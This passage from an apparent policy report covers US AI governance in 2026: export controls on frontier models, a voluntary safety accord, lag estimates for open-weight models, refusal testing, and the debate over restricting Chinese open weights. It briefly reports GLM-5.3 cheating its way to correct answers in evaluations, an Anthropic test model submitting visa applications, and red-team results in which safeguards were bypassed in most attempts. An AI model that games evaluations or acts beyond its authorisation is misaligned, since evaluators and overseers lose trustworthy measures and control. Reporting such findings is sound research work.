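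It explains much less about where the power came from. Commerce relied on a 2018 export statute, so neither the veto of SB 1047 nor the lack of a federal frontier law prevented the letter. The administration had not been enthusiastic about safety rules either. According to Ball, a draft executive order that leaked in late 2025 dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion". He argues that people who played down the danger left the government unprepared, and that it improvised once Mythos made the danger hard to deny. Marc Andreessen and others instead blamed the people who had given the warnings. Ball's account fits the timing better, since the warnings had been loud for three years and the controls arrived about two months after the model. An opponent of regulation who wants to prevent a repeat of the June controls would also need legislation, because Congress would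 have to narrow export law.

Supporters of regulation conclude that the missing statute caused the arbitrariness. On the day it lost its models, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law could have required Commerce to hand over the Amazon report, compare Fable with other models and decide by a fixed date. The disagreement about one jailbreak might then have lasted days instead of weeks.

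But a statute did apply in June, and House members had quoted its procedures to the department, which Kessler said did not need a review. Procedures restrain officials only when a court can enforce them quickly and no other law lets officials avoid them. Conner recognizes that officials may turn to other laws, and wants disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override whatever authority the president uses. A frontier law would also have to define an unacceptable risk. If Ball is right that no one yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, Congress would have to leave much of that judgment to officials, who would therefore keep some of their discretion.

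Neither camp says much in defense of the government's caution. If the Amazon finding had been as serious as officials feared, a month of hearings would have been a poor response. Withdrawing a closed model is also easy to undo, which is a reason both to allow an emergency suspension on thin evidence and to make it expire within days unless officials can justify it. Conner asks for something similar, a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to safeguards.

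### Auditors by the end of the year

In the fall the administration moved toward written promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on September 29 covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

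Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports, and one of them, defense undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system to receive them. They discussed no new laws or rules. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

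Clayton may also let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). In December the White House announced that the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) would hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

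Ball had recommended private auditors in June, because government pay and procurement rules make it hard to attract the right experts. He wanted them to check whether laboratories follow their own safety frameworks, and to look closely at how they use AI to build better AI. Under his plan, the government would license the auditors, and a laboratory without a certificate might lose government contracts or protection from lawsuits. Under the accord, however, the companies choose and hire their own inspectors, the same arrangement that failed with credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis. The auditors are also due to start before the control standards are finished, although they could begin with the frameworks that California already requires.

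The accord addresses few of the complaints about what happened in June. It gives developers no criteria for a release and no way to contest a decision, and because it is voluntary, it does not stop Commerce from sending another letter.

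## Summer 2026: open models a few months behind

While the US government was deciding who could use Fable 5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI was preparing to release an almost equally capable model that anyone could use. It announced the model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 came back online, and released the weights on July 27.

### Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot called K3 the largest open-weight model in the world. The model contains 896 specialized parts, or "experts", and uses only 16 of them for each token, so only about 50 billion parameters are active at a time.

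Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models, reported in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that K3 came second on one general ranking of models, third on another and first on a leaderboard for web-page code. Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, which usually means using far more tokens than similar tests of Fable or Sol. He guessed that K3 was about six months behind the closed frontier, and at least four.

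Epoch AI lists Moonshot's original Kimi K2 as restricting use and April's K2.6 as unrestricted. Neither kind of licence makes a model open source in the strict sense, which requires information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with that information.

Few people who download K3 can run it. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200, a common data-center chip, holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 20 of them, or ten if the operator compresses each parameter to half a byte. A top gaming card holds only 32 gigabytes, which rules out nearly all home users, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could rent the chips. Moonshot itself ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch (Krywko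 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once the weights were released, other companies could host the model too.

### How to measure a lag

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model first reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. That date was four months earlier on average. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for the period since the start of 2023.

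Because index scores are estimates, the researchers recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the comparisons. This test gave a lag of four months. The lag would have been six months if they had required the open model's main estimate to be higher. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, with a plausible range of 148 to 159, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 may count as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the 5 percent test, but not under the stricter one.

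A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of task that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and their task length was doubling every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months

If closed models had been doubling every 3.9 months, as Mozilla found open ones were, the same lead would have amounted to only 3.1 months. A shorter lag can therefore mean that open models are catching up or that open and closed models are both improving faster. Mowshowitz wrote that the gap had shrunk in months but that "the months are denser now".

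*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3, gives the newest figures. For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, but 93 days behind by December 3. The lag drops whenever a better open model appears, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Release-day figures therefore make open models look closer than they usually are, a problem Epoch's daily average avoids.

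*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a separate estimate for cyberattack skills, a lag of four to seven months, which both sides of the debate cite. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as two closed models released four months earlier. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

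In October, Epoch published its own cyber estimate, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In it, Barry found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average for January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
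| Mozilla | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber, open models of April to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General capability, K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how far open models lag in cyber skills are mostly longer than estimates of their general lag, partly because the cyber tasks are long. Small weaknesses matter more in a 32-step attack than in a short exercise. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 50 steps in a row 61 percent of the time, while a model that is right 98 percent of the time does so 36 percent of the time. AISI treats its long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking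 skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. But real attacks are more like the simulations than the short tasks, even though the simulated networks have no active defenders.

Some tests have also become too easy to separate the models. CAISI put GLM-5.2 through a range of them in July:

| Test (scores in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
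| Graduate-level science questions, public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| Fixing real software issues, public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language, private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| Building software exploits, public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

The gap appears closed in the first two rows, but the fourth is especially informative because Z.ai could not have trained on a test that CAISI kept private. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on this test CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI also reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Developers can do this without cheating, by building practice exercises that closely resemble the tests.

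GLM-5.3's cyber results are similarly uneven. It reportedly beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one public test of finding software flaws but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Taken alone, the first result would mean there was no lag. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some evaluations (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). If evaluators miss such violations, a score overstates what the model can do.

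Unreleased models distort the comparison in the same direction. A laboratory may finish a model months before the public sees it, and Epoch's index leaves out models without enough public scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, and they estimate a delay of 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and Fable's release. With a 114-day delay, an open model four months behind the best public model is nearly eight months behind the leading laboratory's best unreleased model. The longer lag matters for loss of control inside a laboratory, while the lag behind public models matters for misuse.

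One distortion runs the other way. AISI did not tune its test set-up to the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Whether the lag is disappearing

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. The updated version of DeepSeek's R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. But the trend is based on only three data points and depends on which models mark the start and end of each era. When they started from GPT-5.2 instead, an open model took six months to catch up. They also say that their staff still prefer to work with Fable 5, although K3 outscored it on their own set of benchmarks.

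Other measurements do not show a steady decline in the lag. Epoch's average rose slightly. Raschka put the lag at release at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for K3, 64 for K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, in December. AISI reported that the cyber lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

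Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, offer a theoretical reason to expect convergence. They start from a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a function of the computation C used to train it:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Each doubling of computation removes about a tenth of the loss above 1.7, so the gains keep getting smaller. They then compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Better chips and algorithms help both, multiplying what a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year. If both start at $1,000, the difference in loss after t years is roughly

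0.85 × [3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

This gap peaks at about 0.20 after just over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, even though by then the leader spends about $340 million on a model and the meek developer still spends only $1,000.

The argument is that being behind will matter less, not that followers will catch up sooner. On the same assumptions, the meek developer's model after ten years only matches the leader's model from almost five years earlier, and that delay keeps growing. Moonshot also isn't meek in this sense, since its budget is growing too.

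The paper assumes the meek developer gets every new algorithm immediately, which would be false if leading companies keep their methods secret. It also measures how well models predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that models trained by trial and error, or on data they generate themselves, may not follow the same curve, and developers now train their leading models partly in these ways. They also accept that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability, particularly when opponents compete. Cyberattack and defense is such a contest, so convergence in loss would be poor evidence that the cyber gap was closing.

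They describe a "governance window" in which a few large developers are far ahead, rules can be narrowly targeted, and trusted organizations can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They expect limits on computation alone to stop working eventually, but they do not conclude that regulation is futile.

### The futility argument

Opponents of rules on frontier developers can make their case even if open models stay a few months behind. An American law binds a handful of American companies. Moonshot did not submit K3 for the government's 30-day review, and Mowshowitz did not expect California or the European Union to enforce their rules against the company for the time being. Opponents argue that within months of any advance, someone outside the law's reach publishes a model with much the same ability, so a law can at most delay the misuse of each new capability by the length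 of the lag. The regulated companies, they add, pay for every review and lose some customers to models that were never reviewed. Lambert thinks much the same of restrictions on open weights themselves, which he says would only have "slightly delayed the inevitable".

A mandatory review can use up part of the delay between leading models and open ones. Suppose a leading company finishes a model in month 0, open models are normally four months behind, and the government reviews the leader's model for three months before allowing its release. How much of the delay remains after the release depends on what the open-model developers were waiting for.

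| | Leader releases | Open model matches it | Controlled access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Review; follower progresses independently | Month 3 | Month 4 | 1 month |
| Review; follower needs the leader's outputs and ideas | Month 3 | Month 7 | 4 months |

An independent follower keeps working during the review and releases its model on schedule, so for one month customers can get the capability only through a controlled service. If the review took five months, the uncontrolled model would reach the public first. A dependent follower cannot start until it sees what the leader has done, so the review delays both equally and controlled access still lasts four months.

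Most real followers probably fall in between. If the lag is L months, the review takes R months, and the follower can't start its last k months of work until the release, then controlled access lasts L − R or k months, whichever is longer. In the example, if k is two, controlled access lasts two months.

The independent case weakens the argument for reviews less than it seems to if defenders can use the model during the review. They would still have four months before attackers got an equivalent, including the three months of the review. The August framework allows something like this, since companies may share a model with trusted partners after up to 30 days. If only the examiners could use the model during the review, defenders would lose three of those four months.

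### How much followers depend on leaders

K3 is evidence for both cases. Lambert believes training on closed models' outputs contributed at most a little to K3, and points to Moonshot's own work on the model's design, which the company says helped make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computation into capability. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it. Fable had been public only about 18 days when Moonshot announced K3. That may have been long enough to improve the last stage of training, but most of K3 must have existed already.

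Followers can also copy ideas without copying outputs. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others work out how and reproduce it. A follower can then start as soon as it learns that something is possible, which may be well before the public can use the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave access to only about 50 companies. By mid-August Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it was also strong at building complete exploits on its own. Fable had reached the public only in June, so the restricted release evidently did not make Z.ai wait four months from public access.

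This is only weak evidence of independence. Z.ai could have learned from GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April, and a model can have abilities like Mythos's and still be weaker. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which benefits when people worry about Chinese open models. Barry's estimate for Epoch put GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind.

One of Mowshowitz's sources suggested that if open developers rely on closed models' outputs, their models should be weakest where closed models refuse to answer. K3 seems to fit, since an early tester found it excellent at ordinary coding but worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his security benchmarks. But another tester put it close to GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws is also evidence against the idea. If the idea held up, closed models' refusals would slow the spread of the skills they are meant to restrict, a benefit the futility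 argument leaves out.

### What a few months can buy

As long as the lag lasts, attackers who rely on open models always work with roughly what the best public models could do four months earlier, while defenders can use something better. Lambert thinks the world could have coped with open weights for Mythos in July, but still calls this lag a "natural buffer" and wants to keep it. AISI describes it as preparation time.

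Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview gave chosen defenders time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model appeared. Someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and users have to install it.

A published fix can help attackers before it reaches users, because it reveals where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox's 200 million users. The model used them to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Using a head start to find flaws could therefore leave people more exposed for a time, unless software makers send out fixes as soon as they publish them. The head start is a sound reply to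 the futility argument, but its value depends on how fast updates reach users as well as on how far open models lag.

A second reply is that the most capable systems are still closed. On December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo. If an attack requires the best model, a closed developer can still detect and stop it, at least for a while. This reply doesn't apply to attacks that a model from last summer can carry out, which may include attacks on a small hospital's old software.

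The size of the largest open models gives governments another point of control. K3 needs data-center chips, and most users will rent the chips or buy access to the model from a hosting company. Fireworks, one such company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A law could require hosts to know their large customers and watch for attacks, much as closed developers do.

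But running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Twenty chips are much harder to notice than the tens of thousands that a frontier training run can use, and AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated attacks with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Models small enough for a home computer also match the frontier within a year, according to an August 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Rules for hosts would add some months of protection against people without their own servers, but almost none against a foreign intelligence agency.

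### What GLM-5.2 refuses

Open and closed models with equal abilities would not be equally easy to misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but none of ten exploit-building tasks with no openly malicious wording. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

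The nonprofit SaferAI got a starker result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. The two evaluations are consistent if GLM-5.2 mainly refuses when users state a harmful intent, which attackers have no reason to do. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did no better in Anthropic's tests, where Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the test. The same methods never worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

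Refusing less is not always worse, because a model that refuses every security task is useless to people defending a network. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help fend off OpenAI's agents in July. Closed models' safeguards also have weaknesses, though developers can fix them for every user at once. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of techniques that worked generally against the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

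Z.ai can do the same only for its own service. CAISI points out that anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals, so its results show the least help an attacker could get from GLM-5.2. Better refusal training by Z.ai would stop some careless or impulsive users but few determined ones. This is at least as good a reason to worry about the next open release as it is to forgo safeguards on American models. People who make the futility argument favor forgoing the safeguards, and they seldom say what they would do about open releases instead.

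### Pushing use out of sight

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights could make matters worse. He points out that few countries can build their own models. Only 39 host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. For the rest, an open model trained by someone else may be the only one they can control. If governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators see less.

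His evidence shows that people evade restrictions. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 percent said they knew or suspected that staff were using banned public AI tools. But neither example involves a ban on open weights or shows how many people obeyed. A restriction that half of all users evaded could still reduce misuse, unless the evaders included all the dangerous users.

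The argument also assumes that regulators can now see what people do with open models. That is partly true of models on commercial hosts, which a ban would drive away, but hardly true of copies on private servers. A hospital that switched from a private copy to a closed service would become more visible to regulators, but it would also have to send patient data to another company, probably a foreign one. Gomes's argument is stronger on that drawback than on visibility.

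He would put the controls in the chips instead. New AI chips would keep signed records of large training runs, regularly report that they were following the rules, and restrict the most capable models to approved installations. He concedes that older chips would stay in use for years without these controls, and that the plan needs the cooperation of a very small number of manufacturers. Restricting the most capable models is also hard to reconcile with his defense of openness. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with older chips can run it outside the system, so the restriction would work only if developers kept those models' weights private.

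## Summer 2026: whether to restrict open weights

In 2025, a year before Kimi K3 appeared, officials in Washington considered four ways to keep Chinese open models out of the United States, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department could put Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations that American firms need a license to supply. Security agencies could publish a warning to discourage companies from using the models. An executive order could let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Commerce also drafted rules under its powers to protect supply chains. Colleagues who favored light regulation stopped all four, but some of those colleagues had left by July 2026, and K3 revived the idea.

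### The accusation against Moonshot

On July 22, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Chiacu reported for Reuters that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using powerful Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation that amounted to theft. Officials objected to companies that collect outputs on a huge scale through fake accounts or in breach of a developer's terms, not to distillation in general. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation.

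The claim about chips has some independent support. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including advanced Blackwell chips, which American rules are meant to keep from Chinese firms. The distillation claim is harder to check. Anthropic had earlier reported that Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so Moonshot had probably trained on some of Claude's outputs. But Fable had been public only briefly before K3's announcement, so distilling it probably explains only part of K3's ability.

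China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked any evidence, and added in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. If the practice is that common, Chinese companies have probably done it too.

It is also unclear what the proposed sanctions could have achieved. Axios described an Entity List designation as effectively cutting off American access to a laboratory's models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) disputes this, because the list restricts exports to the named company and does not stop an American from downloading a public file. The president's emergency economic powers have a similar gap, since the law that grants them exempts informational materials. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government has a firmer legal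 basis for restricting services and transactions, such as an American cloud company's contract with Moonshot.

Senior administration officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on cloud companies' dealings with Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, they turned instead to making American models more competitive.

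Members of Congress focused on government purchasing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a House bill that would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defense bill would do the same for the Defense Department. The Senate provision names ten developers and also covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning or distillation, which could affect American companies. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the coding startup Cursor used Kimi to help build its AI agent, and that Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate some training data for its model Inkling. Such rules may protect government systems from hidden flaws, but they don't stop attackers from using the models.

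### The July letter

Silicon Valley's most public response was the open letter against "premature restrictions". The letter had 25 signatories when it came out on July 24 (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. OpenAI and Google signed within days (Techdirt, 2026), and the list grew to more than 250 names, but Anthropic never signed.

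The full text, which Microsoft hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes economic and security arguments for open weights. The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small businesses use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that nobody can recall released weights or easily trace modified copies. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open ones. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and public support for computing and shared training data.

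The economic case for open weights is stronger than the security case. The security case relies on the history of open-source software, where anyone can find a flaw and publish a fix. Those fixes work because users replace the faulty version, but an attacker whose model will help attack a hospital has no reason to install a safer one. Open models help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 against OpenAI's agents, but whether they help defenders more than attackers depends on the kind of attack.

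The companies' positions mostly match what they sell.

| Company | Signed | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | First day | Chips for training and running any model |
| Microsoft | First day | Cloud computing and software |
| Meta | First day | Social media and advertising; released Llama's weights but kept its 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | First day | Investments in startups, many of which build on other companies' models |
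| Hugging Face | First day | A platform for sharing open models |
| Google | Days later | Cloud computing and closed Gemini models; also releases smaller open ones |
| OpenAI | Days later | Closed models; has also released open ones |
| Anthropic | No | Closed models only |

The letter committed its signatories to very little. It did not mention China, although officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. A company can also oppose "premature" restrictions while supporting later ones. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness", and called for a national framework without explaining how it would treat open models.

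David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". But Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observed that nobody had admitted to leading the side that favored restrictions. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides was hiding the difficult parts of the question.

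### Whether open models starve the frontier

One of the summer's most discussed arguments against open weights was mainly about money. Dean Ball, who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, made it the day after Moonshot announced K3, in a post that onusoz (2026) copied in full. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". Many accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, favor open weights, and Ball thought they were working against their own goal. With some steps that he left implicit, the argument runs:

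1. A company spends an enormous sum to train a frontier model and recovers it by charging more than the model costs to run.
2. If a nearly equal open model is available, any hosting company can sell a similar service for little more than its running cost.
3. Customers switch or demand lower prices, and the frontier company's margin shrinks.
4. The company has less profit to reinvest, and investors value it less highly.
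5. Spending on data centers and new models falls, so the frontier advances more slowly.
6. Eventually only the state will pay for frontier models, an outcome that Ball called "full AI communism".

Ball said that while he was in government, supposed accelerationists had lobbied him for a federal data center, costing at least $10 billion, where startups could train models at public expense and give them away.

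K3 did put pressure on prices. Fortune reported that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, while Fable cost $50. But the saving disappears if K3 needs more than about 3.3 times as many tokens for the same job, and Ball himself found it "token hungry". Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* notes that open models are not free, because somebody has to pay to run them.

Lower margins also don't necessarily mean lower profits. Suppose a company charges $50 for a million tokens that cost it $20 to generate. If competition pushes the price down to $35, its margin halves from $30 to $15, but it makes the same profit if it sells twice as many tokens. The fourth step therefore depends on how much more AI people buy when it gets cheaper.

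Kristian Stout, writing on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, objected mainly to the last step, arguing that a product can become a commodity without the state having to supply it. Linux is free and does much of what Windows does, yet private companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on it. When one layer of an industry becomes cheap, investment moves to the layers around it. Nvidia, for instance, profits when free models increase the demand for chips. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, a startup that released its first open-weight model in October.

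This is a good answer to the prediction about the state, but it applies less to the pace of frontier research. Thousands of programmers improved Linux in small steps, whereas someone has to pay for a frontier training run all at once. A company that sells chips or cloud services may be willing to pay, but perhaps not as much as a laboratory that expects to sell the model itself.

Stout also argues that Ball cannot claim both that frontier models are very valuable and that open weights will end investment in them. But both can be true, because a model can earn a lot and still lose its lead before it recovers its training cost. If a model earns $1 billion a month until an open model catches up, a six-month lead brings in $6 billion and a three-month lead $3 billion. A model that costs $4 billion to train is then worth building only if the lead lasts six months.

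Some officials described cheap Chinese models as dumping, meaning that a state-backed rival sells below cost to destroy a domestic industry. Stout replies that this works only if the rival can raise prices later, which is hard for a company that gives its models away. But the company can keep its next model closed. Nathan Lambert suspects that Chinese planners want AI companies to gain users first and profits later, as happened with cars and solar panels.

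Lambert accepts most of Ball's economics. He writes in Interconnects, which also signed the July letter, that open models will reduce the frontier laboratories' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, though he doesn't expect this to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He thinks this is good for society because slower progress at the frontier gives people more time to deal with new capabilities, and power is less concentrated. He also expects cheaper models to spread AI through the economy as businesses adapt them to their own work, which starts slowly but may eventually have larger effects.

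His answer also resolves the contradiction Ball saw. Someone who wants AI in every clinic and factory can favor open weights even if they delay the next frontier model. That delay would also give people who fear catastrophe a reason to favor open weights, because it would leave more time to prepare. Ball's argument is therefore a weak basis for restricting open models on safety grounds. Ball didn't use it that way, and thought models like K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous.

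Ball did not ask for a ban either. He guessed that officials would instead create doubt about Chinese models, for example through a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, until regulated companies stopped using them. Stout calls this protectionism that avoids the usual burden of proving harm. Companies would also be unable to tell what the rule was, which is the fault Ball had found in the June release controls.

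### Two formal models of openness

Two groups of researchers have used game theory to study how openness rules affect the market. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines laws such as the EU AI Act that exempt open-source models from some duties. A regulator decides how open a model must be to qualify, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets a penalty for models that fall short. A developer with a finished general-purpose model and a specialist company bargain over how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to spend on improving it for a particular use.

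Opening an AI model makes it cheaper for the specialist to improve and lets the developer pass on the cost of running it, but the developer gives up license revenue for a smaller gain in reputation. In this theoretical model, a developer with a strong AI model tends to keep it closed because it sells well without a specialist's help, while a developer with a weak one tends to partly open it. That matches Ball's guess that Chinese companies publish weights partly because few people would pay for Chinese models that lag behind the frontier.

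The effect of a rule depends on the model's starting performance. Suppose that is 0.1, and that without regulation the developer keeps the model closed and the developer and the specialist each earn about 0.05. If a penalty leads the developer to open the model halfway on the openness scale, and the developer's bargained share is 80 percent, the specialist raises performance to about 0.25. The developer then earns about 0.06 and the specialist 0.10, so both are better off. With a starting performance of 1, the same kind of rule helps the specialist at the developer's expense. If the regulator requires too much openness for the size of the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the model closed. If the required openness and the penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws the model.

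*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds competition over time. An established developer sets a high or low fee and decides how much technical information to publish. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, adapts the model for its users. In a second period, a rival offers another model, and the deployer can switch.

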